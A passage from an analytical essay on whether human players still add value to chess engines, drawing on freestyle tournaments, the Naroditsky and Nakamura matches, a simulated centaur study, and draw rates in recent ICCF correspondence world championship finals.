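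In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) suggest why players could agree with Stockfish more often without making smaller errors. They looked more closely at 129 games from three freestyle finals and 84 games between leading engines of the same period. For each set of positions, they estimated the players' strength and how often a hypothetical player rated 3050 would pick the analysing engine's first choice.

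| Games, 2007–08 | Estimated rating | Rating, first 60 moves only | Predicted agreement at 3050 | Agreement, first 60 moves only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freestyle finals | 3106 | 3112 | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Engines alone | 2985 | 3056 | 59.5% | 62.2% |

The agreement columns hold the player's strength fixed, so their differences come from the positions. In a forcing position only one move avoids disaster, and any strong player will find it. Freestyle games contained more such positions, so a player rated 3050 would match the engine 5.5 percentage points more often in them without playing any better. This probably explains part of the freestyle lead in move-matching.

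Regan and colleagues saw the forcing positions as a sign of human influence, because the teams used much the same engines as those in the test matches. Engines playing alone tended to play waiting moves and keep their options open, while people steered the games towards an earlier crisis.

The freestyle players also had higher estimated ratings than the engines, by 121 points overall but only 56 when the comparison stops at move 60, because long endings had pulled the engines' rating down. The smaller gap predicts a score of about 58% for the freestyle players. The analysis used Rybka 3, and many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, which may have inflated their ratings. Regan repeated his larger study with Stockfish 4 to avoid that problem.

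Neither study isolates the human contribution. The freestyle games include some in which entrants let an engine play by itself, which would hide an effect of human help. Freestyle entrants could also use much faster computers than those in the test matches, and the advantage from faster hardware could be mistaken for an effect of human help.

A more basic limitation is that agreement with Stockfish 4 doesn't show who chose the move. Nobody in 2007 could have copied a move from an engine released in 2013, so a match is evidence that the move was good, but the player's own engine may have ranked the same move first. A player who simply accepted the engine's move, one who weighed it and agreed, and one who found the move against the engine's advice would all get the same credit. A mismatch doesn't show who chose the move either. If Stockfish 4 ranked 23.h3 first in the ZackS game, the move that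 Cramton and Stephen thought hardest about would count as an error.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need a record of what the engines were proposing when the player moved, like the one Althöfer published for his game against Boldt. Regan's 3,226 freestyle games have no such record. If they did, a researcher could find the moves where a team overruled its engine and count how often Stockfish 4 rated the team's move higher and how often it rated the rejected move higher.

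## Does a human still make a strong engine stronger?

The best centaurs of 2005 to 2008 finished slightly ahead of the best engines playing alone. Engines have since gained hundreds of rating points and people have not, so a person who wants to improve an engine's play now has to find mistakes in much stronger moves.

Whether the person helps depends on what we compare the team with. Suppose a player rated 2500 uses an engine rated 3300, and together they play at 3200. The team is 700 points stronger than the player alone, which is augmentation. But there is no synergy, because the engine alone is 100 points stronger than the team and would score about 64% against it. A player who copies every move from the same engine reaches 3300, which is 800 points of augmentation and still no synergy.

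One member of a computer chess forum bet that a monkey with Stockfish could become a correspondence grandmaster. Blass replied in *Nakamura vs Stockfish, public match 8/23* that he holds that title and had the same feeling. But he thought many players could still make an engine stronger, especially an older one on slow hardware.

Testing a person with a weaker engine against a stronger one can mislead in the other direction. If our player uses an engine rated 3000 and the team plays at 3100, the person has added 100 points to the rating. Against an opponent rated 3300, the team would be expected to score only 24 points from 100 games. We would see the synergy only by comparing that with the 15 points the weaker engine would be expected to score alone.

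### Grandmasters with the weaker engine

Althöfer (2000) tested this at the University of Jena in August 2000. A grandmaster with a slow computer played shuffle chess against a program running alone on a fast one. Because shuffle chess leaves no memorised openings to rely on, the grandmaster had to contribute during the game. The abstract of his report, *A One-Sided Advanced Chess Match*, gives no score.

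A match in July 2014 is much better documented. The American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky played four games against Stockfish 5, rated 3290, with help from Rybka 3, a 2008 engine rated about 3050. He could try out moves on his computer at any time. Each side had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and Stockfish had no opening book, the file of prepared moves that engines normally start from. Naroditsky (2014), in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, wrote that he doubted he would win but was practically sure that he and Rybka would be hard to beat. They lost three games and drew one.

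By the Elo formula, Rybka alone would have an expected score of 0.8 points in four games against Stockfish. The team scored 0.5. If Naroditsky had added the 200 Elo points that Althöfer claimed for his own teams, the expected score would have been about 1.8. The result shows no sign of synergy, though four games are too few to rule out a small amount.

Naroditsky's notes are more useful than the score because he often recorded what Rybka recommended. The verdicts below come from his own analysis after the match.

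| Game and move | Rybka's advice | Played | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, move 15 | h3 | h3 | Decisive mistake |
| 1, move 28 | axb5 | a5 | Rybka was right |
| 2, move 16 | bxc5 | bxa5 | Naroditsky was right |
| 2, move 56 | h4 | h4 | Threw away a likely draw |
| 3, move 13 | Qe1 | Qe1 | Harmless |
| 3, move 15 | Nxa4 | Ne2 | Rybka was right |
| 4, opening | Not the King's Indian | King's Indian | Led to the only draw |

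He accepted the two worst moves he took from Rybka without thinking them through. By his own account he played 15.h3 "blindly", and it lost a pawn for nothing. In the second game, exhausted after defending a blocked position for more than 50 moves, he quickly played 56...h4, which Rybka ranked first only briefly. He wrote afterwards that he would never have chosen it if he had given the position any thought. He also rejected good suggestions from Rybka, in the first game because he had lost faith in it by move 28, and in the third because he disliked the open file that its move would have given Black.

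In the drawn game, his choice of opening helped. He chose the King's Indian Defence because he knew it best and thought engines handled closed centres poorly. Stockfish let him block the position, though this damaged the pawn structure. It then moved its pieces back and forth for about 50 moves while still evaluating its side as clearly better. Rybka also contributed, since its top choice on move 10 had made the blockade possible.

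Five weeks later Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, tried a similar match. According to *GM Nakamura Tries to Prove He is No Stockfish*, he was to use Rybka on a 2008 laptop for two games, then play two more with extra material and no engine. ChessNetwork's *Stockfish vs Hikaru Nakamura + Rybka* lists Stockfish's computer as an eight-core desktop, so the gap between the engines was probably wider than their ratings suggest. Two assisted games are too few to measure synergy between player and engine. Neither match included a control in which Rybka played Stockfish without human help on the same computers.

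### The Freestyle Battle 2014

The Freestyle Battle 2014, a computer-assisted tournament held earlier that year, came closer to a fair comparison. Its 30 invited entrants each played all the others over 29 rounds on the InfinityChess server, with 90 minutes a game plus 15 seconds a move. Before every round, entrants chose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically from an opening book they had prepared. Sixteen always played as centaurs and two always used an engine alone. The other 12 switched between the two, sometimes because they had other plans that evening.

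The tournament director, Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted 96 games between centaurs and unassisted engines in the first 18 rounds.

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaur score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish, several versions | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic, a private engine | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
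| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The centaurs led 53½–42½, a rating advantage of about 40 points, but they had White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, which averages to 54%, or an advantage of about 31 points. Allowing for chance, they could be anywhere from about 10 points worse than the engines to 70 points better.

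The centaurs won 24 games, 20 of them with White. Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening and almost vanished when they got nothing from it. A person can do much of that work before the game, and the owners of the unassisted engines had also done some of it by preparing the opening books. The comparison therefore measures what people added during play, plus any difference in how well the two sides had prepared.

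Hardware also made the result harder to interpret. Cryptic scored evenly against the centaurs while running on two of the strongest machines in the event, and centaurs usually had two computers. An engine playing alone also saved the seconds a person spends reading the screen and entering moves, and it could calculate without interruption during the opponent's turn.

One game from round nine shows what a person could still have added. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, exchanged queens and drew after several engines evaluated the position as roughly equal. He could have won with the queen check 34...Qh4+, which prepares a rook sacrifice whose benefit appears only about ten moves later. In Nickel's tests, Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the check as the best move, and Stockfish took three minutes. When the user entered the check and the next three half-moves by hand, Stockfish found the rook sacrifice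 in half a minute. To find the win, Günes only had to suspect that the check was worth examining and have an engine analyze that line. His opponent, William Fuller, saw the danger because his copy of Komodo was showing it while Günes thought.

Anson Williams and his helpers won the tournament with 20½ points out of 29, a point ahead of Alvin Alcala, according to the table in The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Williams and Alcala were both established specialists in this kind of chess.

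Nickel hoped to follow it with an open tournament that June and a world championship match at a real venue. But the format was already short of decisive games and strong players. Centaurs drew 72.5% of their games against each other. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) reports that the average chess rating of participants in centaur events fell from 2462 in 2005, when grandmasters were curious about them, to 1928 by 2014. The frequent draws and the decline in playing strength probably did as much to end such tournaments as any proof that the human no longer helped.

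### Which skills predicted success?

Krakowski and colleagues, who study business strategy, followed the same people through ordinary, centaur and engine chess. They identified 112 players who had entered centaur or engine tournaments up to 2017 and also collected those players' ordinary tournament games since 2000. In the engine tournaments, the program chose every move, but a person had selected the program, adjusted its settings and prepared its openings.

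In 4,929 ordinary games, a chess rating 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points, after accounting for the opponent's rating and other factors such as colour and time limit. In 905 centaur games, the same advantage in ordinary chess rating made no detectable difference to the chance of winning and only slightly reduced the chance of losing. The rating of the player's engine didn't predict results either, probably because everyone could get a strong one cheaply.

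Earlier success as a centaur did predict later success. Each player had a separate rating for centaur games, and players rated one standard deviation higher were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win. Players who had used more different engines also lost less often. Centaur skill had no clear relation to ordinary chess skill. In engine tournaments the relation was, if anything, negative, but that estimate comes from only 84 games and could easily be due to chance.

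This supports part of Kasparov's claim about process, since knowing how to work with engines mattered and being a better chess player hardly did. It doesn't show that chess knowledge is useless, because the sample's average rating was about 1800 and nearly everyone in it played well by the general public's standards. We can't infer from the study how a complete beginner would do.

The main models also don't measure how fast each player's computer was, so a player who kept winning with a better machine would look skilled. Even if the skill is real, it only shows that some centaurs play better than others. Suppose three people use the same 3300 engine, and their teams play at 3290, 3250 and 3200 because each person replaces some of the engine's moves with worse ones. Their past results would predict their future ones, yet all three would do better by always playing the engine's move.

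### A simulated team

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) rebuilt Althöfer's triple brain with three programs. Maia, a program trained on human games to predict what a person would play, stood in for the human player and was set to the level of a player rated 1900. Its partner was Leela, an engine that learned only by playing against itself. Neither program searched ahead. A third program, the selector, took the coordinator's place.

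In the first experiment Maia and Leela were about equally strong. The team played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish, starting from each of 500 opening positions once as White and once as Black. The last column below shows the scores converted with the Elo formula.

| Selector | Score per game | Rating gain over Maia alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, Leela alone | 0.35 | – |
| None, Maia alone | 0.40 | – |
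| Stockfish 14, searching one half-move | 0.48 | 55 |
| Stockfish 14, best result with deeper search | 0.50 | 70 |
| Selector trained on this team's results | 0.54 | 100 |
| Oracle | 0.80 | 310 |

A selector that chose randomly between Maia's and Leela's moves scored between the two engines. Althöfer had likewise found in 1988 that choosing by coin flip added little. Mixing the two styles therefore helped only if the selector chose well between them.

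Making the Stockfish selector stronger hardly improved the team. At its deepest setting, Stockfish would have scored 0.94 playing the games itself, but it reached only about 0.50 as a selector. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it evaluated each move as if a strong player would follow it up, even though Maia and Leela would play the rest of the game. It may therefore have chosen moves that depended on follow-ups they wouldn't find.

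The trained selector did better with less information. It was given the position but not the two proposed moves, so it had to learn which partner's move to choose in which kind of position. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed in a training game, the researchers played out the rest of the game once with each move, and the selector learned from the results. It also learned some chess, such as giving more weight to pieces under attack, though nobody had taught it how the pieces move. The researchers looked for a simple rule behind its choices, such as choosing Maia's move when the king is exposed, but found none that worked.

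The gains shrank as the partners became unequal. The trained selector and the Stockfish selector both still beat Leela alone when Leela was somewhat stronger, but neither did with the two strongest versions of Leela. The oracle still produced large gains even then, and Shoresh and Loewenstein describe this as considerable potential for synergy.

The oracle's 0.80 can mislead as a measure of that potential, because some of it must come from knowledge that no player has. At each disagreement, the oracle tried both moves, played each game to the end against an exact copy of the opponent, and picked the move that turned out better. Suppose two moves are equally good and each wins half the time, depending on how later play goes. Someone who could watch both games finish before choosing would win whenever at least one of them was a win, or 75% of the time if the outcomes were independent, even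 though no player could recognise either move as better.

The oracle's results prove that some sequences of Maia's and Leela's moves could beat that opponent. The oracle seldom chose the weaker partner's moves, so most of them were best ignored. No people took part, so the results don't show whether a person could pick out the valuable ones.

### How large is the gap now?

In May 2025 Nakamura, by then ranked second in the world, lost a series of online blitz games 14–2 to LeelaKnightOdds, a version of Leela that began every game without one of its knights. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes the program as specially tuned for playing a knight down. Even with the extra knight, Nakamura's score was what we'd expect of a player rated about 340 points below his opponent.

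About a decade earlier, the engine Komodo gave Nakamura smaller handicaps, such as a pawn or four free moves, in the match covered by *Komodo Beats Nakamura In Final Battle*. Blitz favours engines, so the two matches aren't directly comparable. A longer game would narrow the gap but still leave Nakamura far behind.

Even with a gap this wide, the stronger side is sometimes wrong. In April 2025 Stockfish evaluated a position against Leela as practically won. Leela then gave up its queen to build a fortress, a set-up with no entry points for the attacking pieces, and the game was drawn after 132 moves. The Spectator points out that people can readily see what Stockfish missed, but Leela found it too. A player running both engines would have needed only to decide which one to trust, without having to spot the fortress first.

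Such positions are rare, which makes it hard for the human partner to help. Suppose an engine makes a serious error once in 500 moves. A grandmaster recognises four out of five of these errors, but also rejects one good move in 50. Over 5,000 moves, the grandmaster corrects eight errors and rejects about 100 good moves. The team gains only if a mistaken rejection does, on average, less than about a twelfth of the harm that a correction prevents. As the engine improves, there are fewer errors to correct, while the grandmaster's false alarms stay about as frequent.

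### Lessons for other kinds of work

In his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, the economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work and predicted that the people who prosper will be those who work well with machines. While writing the book, he saw rankings of human and computer performances similar to those Regan later published on the University at Buffalo site. Silberzahn (2018) told business readers in *Artificial Intelligence* that their next competitor would be a person who worked better with a machine than they did.

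Both forecasts are mainly about competition between people who have machines, and the chess evidence on that is fairly good. Krakowski and colleagues found a skill that separated one centaur from another and that ordinary chess ratings did not capture. But readers would be wrong to conclude from the forecasts that employers will always want the person. An employer choosing between a centaur and a machine alone needs evidence that the centaur does better, and the early tournaments showed only a modest and shrinking advantage.

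Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, use "centaur" in a different sense, for models that have learned from human intuition, including language models tuned with human feedback. They quote Kasparov's claim about process and argue that much of AI's future lies with such models. These models don't need a person to approve their decisions, so chess tournaments provide little evidence about them. Better evidence comes from a project with the Mayo Clinic on transplant recipients, in which a model that combined an algorithm with experts' intuition outperformed both the best algorithm and the best experts. That would be synergy, whether or not centaurs win at chess.

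The opposite lesson, that the centaur era is over, has become just as popular. You On AI's *The Chess Complementarity Shift* dates the turning point to when engines were about 400 rating points above the strongest human, and claims that by 2020 the best engines were decisively stronger than any human-engine combination. This can't be literally true, because a person who plays every move the engine proposes is as strong as the engine, apart from a little lost time. The claim must be that people who intervene do more harm than good.

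The 400-point threshold is doubtful too. Magnus Carlsen reached his record rating of 2882 in May 2014, and Stockfish 5 was rated 3290 that summer, so the gap was already about 400 points, as far as human and engine ratings can be compared. That year, centaurs scored 56% against unassisted engines in the Freestyle Battle. The size of today's gap makes it likely that their advantage has since disappeared, but the gap alone doesn't show it.

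Few researchers are directly measuring whether a human still makes a strong engine stronger. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) classified 84 groups of chess studies published from 2023 to 2026. Most of the work concerned how people and programs assess positions and select moves, and less of it explored how they collaborate. Ciancarini and Pareschi also warn that a study doesn't demonstrate synergy just by showing that people play better with an engine's help.

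Settling the question for chess would require a match between a person using an engine and the same engine alone, with equal hardware, opening preparation and time. If the person adds 10 rating points, the pair should score 51.4%. If nine in ten games are drawn, distinguishing that score from chance would take about 500 games.

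## What does a correspondence player decide when everyone has an engine?

Correspondence players have days for each move, so they aren't limited by time as the centaurs were in faster tournaments. Their opponents have strong engines too, and a player who only copies the engine's first choice will usually draw. To win, a player has to find something the opponent's engine doesn't show.

Under the current ICCF rules, players decide their own moves but may use engines and any other public source. They may get help from other people only in team events. The rules ban "mirror games", in which a player copies one opponent's moves against another, but contain nothing about copying every move from Stockfish.

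The ICCF does ask players for reasons in one procedure. If a game is still unfinished when the event has to close, an adjudicator decides the result, and a player who claims a win must support the claim with analysis. A win claim without any analysis becomes a draw claim. The rules give "the chess engine says I am winning" as an example of insufficient support, and they recommend a mixture of moves and words that describes the plan.

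### From receipt to reply

Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd correspondence world championship in October 2022. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), he writes that the work starts before the first move, with a month for reviewing all the opponents' games. Databases supply those games, and online collections of engine analysis include evaluations of almost any opening move. The player decides which opponent to target and which of that opponent's habits to exploit.

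When an opponent's move arrives, the server emails the player and starts the clock. The player searches a database for earlier games with the same position or, if there are none, with a similar pawn structure. The player then has to judge whether a plan that worked in one of those games would work here.

Next, the engine searches the position and supplies a list of candidate moves. Edwards has two servers that can examine nearly 100 million positions a second, and in one game he ran searches of five days or more on every move. At full speed, a five-day search covers about 43 trillion positions, compared with 696 million in the Berlin search from the opening section. ICCF's standard clock allows five days a move on average, so he must have done some of this searching while his opponent was thinking. Edwards had 16 games in progress at once, so he also had to decide which positions deserved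 the computing time.

Players can also compare engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, singles out Leela and Stockfish. He also trains his own neural networks on top correspondence games, according to the notes to the podcast Back in America. If the engines disagree, the player decides which one to trust in that type of position. If one engine gives several moves nearly the same evaluation, Edwards thinks a person would be "daft" to play the top one automatically.

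Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, told Nastasio (2018) in *Talking modern correspondence chess* how he uses the engine's list of suggested moves. He plays the suggested lines forward on the board, assesses the positions they lead to, then goes back and looks for alternatives. He also makes the engine search his own ideas, and moves that neither he nor the engine had considered. He keeps notes in sections by type of move, such as pawn moves or knight moves, which makes it harder to overlook a move just because the engine didn't list it. He decides which positions the engine evaluates, and the move he finally plays isn't always the one with the highest evaluation.

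In 2005, the two amateurs of ZackS restarted the engine's search from positions deep inside a line. A correspondence player can do this repeatedly for days and carry the results back to the current position. Edwards says strong players do this even with lines the engine has already rejected.

Once seven pieces remain, a player can claim a tablebase win or draw on the server. A tablebase win counts even if it would break the 50-move rule, which otherwise lets either player claim a draw after 50 moves each without a capture or a pawn move. The player's last real decision is therefore whether to allow the exchanges that lead to a seven-piece position.

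Finally, the player sends the move. Under the ICCF's Laws of Correspondence Chess (2020), a move is final once the player has pressed "submit" and "accept". The player may also send conditional moves, which are replies prepared for a move the opponent is likely to make. The engine has no part in this step, and a slip can waste all the earlier work. One of Edwards's two wins in the world championship final came from a clerical error.

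### Overruling, steering and choosing among equals

On many moves the player accepts the engine's choice. Otherwise, the player usually contributes in one of three ways. Overruling means playing a move that the engine rates below another. Steering means heading for positions that engines misjudge, even if the engine rates the moves that lead there as acceptable. The player may also have to choose among moves that the engine rates equal. Edwards gives examples of all three in his two articles.

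| Opponent | Edwards's decision | What the engines showed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hagen, 2014 | Rook to b4, king to c1 | A good evaluation only from later positions | Win |
| Haugen, 2016 | 9.Nd1 | 9.a3 was better | Win |
| Lobanov, 2017 | 12.Bd3 | The move lost a piece | Win |
| Cruzado Dueñas | 21.Rb5 | 21.O-O was better | Win |
| Osipov, 2020 | 10.Nb5 | A poor evaluation | Draw |
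| Osipov, 2020 | Moves 45 to 70 | More than a dozen equal moves each time | Draw |

He picked these examples himself after the games, and he doesn't publish the engines' output. We can't tell from them how often he overruled an engine and was wrong.

After 20 moves of Edwards's game against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas, each side had a queen, two rooks, a bishop and six pawns. White's bishop moved on light squares and Black's on dark ones. An opening book from 2014 listed only castling here, and the engines of the time also chose it, because White comes out a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that the extra pawn was useless. In the resulting endgame, Black can draw by setting up a blockade on the dark squares, which White's bishop can never attack.

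Edwards played 21.Rb5 instead, which exchanged a pair of rooks and left White with a pawn on the b-file that no black pawn could stop. By move 32 the queens were gone too, but each side still had a rook, and White's could attack the dark squares that the bishop couldn't reach. White's king went to the a-file and then back to the h-file, and Edwards won on move 77. This is the clearest independent evaluation in his account, because he can explain why the engine's number was misleading and another player can check his explanation.

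Edwards prepared 12.Bd3 before his game with Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. The move lets Black trap a white knight at the edge of the board by move 15, which makes it look like a blunder. But White then wins by force with 16.Bxh7+, sacrificing the bishop to draw Black's king into the open. Edwards had written a book about this sacrifice.

The engines rejected 12.Bd3 for days, although the sacrifice 16.Bxh7+ comes only eight half-moves later. Edwards suspects that engines avoid lines that look lost early in the search. When he entered the position after the sacrifice, a deep engine search confirmed the win. He describes the move as "human inspired and computer confirmed". Lobanov realised the danger by move 14 and avoided the sacrifice, but lost anyway.

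Edwards found the candidate move and a reason to keep analysing it, and the engine proved that it worked. He doesn't say whether he would have played 12.Bd3 without the engine. He attributes the win partly to Russian players' difficulty in getting powerful computers, so a better-equipped opponent might have seen the sacrifice in time.

A player can also reject an engine's top move without thinking the evaluation is wrong. Against Arild Haugen, Edwards played 9.Nd1 instead of 9.a3, which the engines ranked first, because he knew how Haugen had answered 9.Nd1 before and had prepared a reply. He thought his line kept the pieces active enough for a chance to win, though he didn't think it was winning. He won the game, which took him into the world championship final.

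Steering begins with the choice of opening. For the final, Edwards searched his opponents' repertoires and found no convincing advantage in the main lines. Against Sergey Osipov he chose the Glek Variation of the Vienna, an unusual opening at this level. Osipov had once responded to it inaccurately, and it let Edwards maneuver for a long time behind locked pawns. Edwards thinks engines are superb at tactics but weak at this kind of long-term planning. In 2025 Stockfish misjudged the fortress in the game from The Spectator, which suggests that engines can still go wrong in blocked positions, although Leela handled that one well.

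Edwards's opponents also tried to steer their games. In the same final, the French grandmaster Michel Lecroq used a move order with 10.Bd2, after which engines tend to recommend an early pawn move, ...a6. That pawn move drives a white knight towards a better square and lets White tie Black down on the queenside for a long time. Edwards delayed ...a6, got back to a line he knew, and drew.

The Osipov game also shows what it is like to choose among equals. After 21 moves the engine gave more than ten moves the same evaluation. Edwards made a plan in four steps:

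1. Threaten to advance White's b-pawn, so that Black pushes the a-pawn to a4.
2. Force Black's b-pawn to b5.
3. Force it on to b4.
4. Force it on to b3.

White could then move the king to safety on the queenside, double the rooks on the g-file and break through with g5.

Black played ...a4 on move 29, but ...b5 came only on move 71. Edwards says forcing ...b5 took 37 moves, which matches the stretch after 33...f6 without a pawn move or capture. He believed he could force ...b4 as well, but not within the 50 moves that the rules allow. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* he gives this as his reason for changing plans. In the magazine article he says instead that Black's king and queen had become awkwardly placed, which made an advance in the centre attractive. He made the advance, but the players drew after 119 moves.

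By the rough measure we applied to Althöfer's game against Boldt, Edwards decided a great deal here. A free choice among 12 equal moves contains log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, so Edwards's choices from moves 45 to 70 contain more than 90 bits, compared with at most 21 for Althöfer's.

But those choices may have had no effect on the result. If the position was a draw whatever White played, the engine was right to rate the moves equal. The result fits that explanation, but it also fits Edwards's own view that he had found a winning plan and ran out of moves to carry it out. An engine search from the position with Black's pawn on b3 would show whether the goal was worth reaching, but not whether White could force Black to allow it.

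Edwards thinks his wins against Cruzado Dueñas and Lobanov belong to the time before neural-network engines, when he could still win by out-researching his opponents. He thinks the new engines have mainly left humans long manoeuvring in fixed structures, which combines steering with choosing among equal moves, and he writes only that this "may be" the main human hope that remains. The magazine article warns more confidently that engines still go wrong between the opening and the middlegame, which would leave some room for overruling them too.

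### Do finalists mostly relay Stockfish?

Edwards insists that the best players don't let their computers choose the moves. Blass and Berger, in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a forum thread about the next final, assume that nobody can beat Stockfish. Berger calls correspondence chess "a dead sport". His evidence is the rating list, whose leaders were active around the time engines took over and will stay there if nobody can beat them. But the same players would also stay on top if everyone at that level had become equally good at working with engines, so the list doesn't show that they are all copying moves.

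Blass also mentions a game in which the losing mistake seems to have been 23...Nc6, where Stockfish suggested 23...Bd5. The loser evidently wasn't relaying Stockfish's choice on that move, at least not from the version or search Blass used, and would have done better to play 23...Bd5.

The same disagreement came up in the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*. One member said that winning is hard when everyone uses an engine "whose rating starts with a 3". Alex Relyea replied that an engine plays little better after ten hours than after ten minutes, but a person can play better with the extra time. Relyea's point supports Edwards's case only if people use those hours to find what the engine misses.

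Players at this level work long hours, but they could spend all of that time running and comparing engine searches and then accept the result. Leonardo Ljubičić said in ChessBase's *Better than an engine* that he needed five or six years of serious work to reach the 28th final, and that the final took about twice as much time as an ordinary strong tournament.

Morrow thought that a player "parroting the engine" on a powerful computer could reach a fairly decent rating but not the top. He was ranked ninth in the United States at the time, using a computer he had owned since 2008, so hardware alone can't explain his ranking. A reader commented that Morrow might be good at examining many computer lines but brought no chess ability to them. Even if that were fair, deciding which lines to examine would still be a contribution, though closer to ZackS's skill than to a grandmaster's.

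Morrow's account is also from 2018. In the same interview he said that engines like Leela wouldn't be able to catch up with the knowledge in correspondence databases, and a year later Leela beat Stockfish in a 100-game match. Players' beliefs about what engines can't do go out of date quickly, and Edwards's may too.

Some people think they could draw with correspondence players by running Stockfish on a laptop, and Edwards has challenged them to prove it. If the laptop drew nearly every game against finalists, the finalists' extra work would not be giving them many winning chances. An ICCF member couldn't run this experiment on a second account, because the 2026 rules ban extra accounts "whether run manually and/or automatically".

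Until somebody tries it, the most plausible reading is that finalists follow the engine on most moves and make a few decisions of their own, mainly with White. Edwards's results in the final fit this. He beat Miroslav Michalek and Steffen Bock, who lost 13 of his 16 games. One of these wins came from the clerical error. Edwards says he let the computer find the draw in three of his games with Black, because his opponents had chosen lines where it could do so easily. He counts only two difficult decisions in his game against Thomas Schwetlick, both before move 15, and he had already made the second in two earlier games.

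## What do the draws in top correspondence chess show?

Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two wins in his 16 games in the final. In the 1960s, his fellow American Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. Edwards recalls Berliner's result in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, where he also says he found serious errors in almost all of his own old correspondence games when he checked them with modern engines.

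The federation publishes a crosstable, a grid of every result, for each final. ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* has 101 draws in 136 games, and ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*, which started six years later, has 123. The table below adds the three most recent finals. Its fifth column leaves out all the games of any player who defaulted, died or apparently stopped playing.

| Final | Started | Games finished | Draws | Draws without that player | Champion's wins minus losses |
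| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24th | 2009 | 136 | 101 (74%) | 93 of 120 (78%) | 6 |
| 29th | 2015 | 136 | 123 (90%) | – | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 136 | 119 (88%) | 116 of 120 (97%) | 2 |
| 33rd | 2022 | 136 | 126 (93%) | 120 of 120 (100%) | 1 |
| 34th | 2024 | About 57 of 105 | All | – | Unfinished |

Five of the 17 players in the 24th final went through it without a loss, and ten did in the 29th.

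### Thirteen losses by one player

The overall draw rate fell slightly in the 32nd final, but only because of Steffen Bock, who lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. In *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*, a member of the US Chess forum reported checking a couple of those losses with Stockfish and finding the final positions even. ICCF's record of Bock's loss to Boris Blitsko is consistent with this. The game stops after 36 moves, with Bock a pawn ahead, Black's knight attacking two of his pawns, and the queens about to be exchanged. Nobody would resign because of that position, so Bock had probably abandoned his games.

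That leaves four decisive games, although The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) finds only one "plain vanilla" win outside Bock's games. Both counts can be right. MercerMe's *Hopewell resident is correspondence chess champ* reports that four players tied on nine points, and according to the US Chess forum nobody won more than two games, so nine points from 16 games means two wins and no losses. Each of the four must have beaten Bock and one other opponent, which accounts for the four games.

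Edwards's other win came from a clerical error. Sergey Osipov beat Thomas Schwetlick in the game The Spectator prints. Osipov gave up a rook for a bishop on move 20 to get a strong knight near Black's king, later let Schwetlick promote a pawn while he played for mate, and won the ending with an extra pawn. Michel Lecroq and Horácio Neto won the other two games. The Spectator does not explain why it leaves those two out, so the final had between one and three ordinary wins in 120 games.

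The clerical error decided who tied for first, because Edwards would have finished half a point behind the other three leaders if he had drawn that game. Bock's collapse did not affect the tie, since all four leaders gained from it equally.

### Ten champions

Aleksandr Dronov, who had won the 22nd, 27th and 29th championships, died on 7 December 2023 while playing in the 33rd final. According to Chessgames' biography, *Aleksandr Dronov*, he drew six of his games and forfeited the other ten. Tani (2025) confirms in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that those ten forfeits were the only decisive games in the event.

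The ten opponents who received a point finished on 8½, with one win and 15 draws. The six who had already drawn with Dronov finished on 8. The ten shared the title, and their half-point lead came entirely from having unfinished games against him when he died.

The usual tie-breaks left the ten players tied. ICCF normally compares the number of wins first, and each player had one. It then uses the Sonneborn-Berger score, which adds the final scores of the opponents a player beat to half the scores of those the player drew with. For each of the ten, that comes to 65.25. They had also drawn all their games with each other.

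Pavel Sváček, a Czech IT specialist, was one of the ten. Hospodářské noviny's *Česko má mistra světa v korespondenčním šachu* reports that the death became known only about half a year later. But another member had mentioned it by the end of December 2023 in the forum thread where Blass and Berger discussed the final.

Javier Ros Padilla and Angel Acevedo Villalba, who both became world champion, drew their game in the final in 15 moves. White's bishop and Black's queen had started to go back and forth between the same squares.

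The 34th final started in December 2024 with 15 players, because the organisers could not find 17 qualified players willing to play. Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, writes that 54% of the games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!" The remaining games may still produce a win, since longer games could be the ones in which a player is pressing for one.

Entries for the preliminary stage rose by 23% in 2026, so the shortage of finalists doesn't mean that people have given up correspondence chess. But Tani had proposed postponing the 35th final to 2027 because he doubted that 17 qualified players would want to play in it.

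### What the federation has changed

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) put "Draws in Modern CC" on the agenda of a congress around 2011. Since then, it has mostly changed its rules for ranking tied players and for dealing with players who stop playing.

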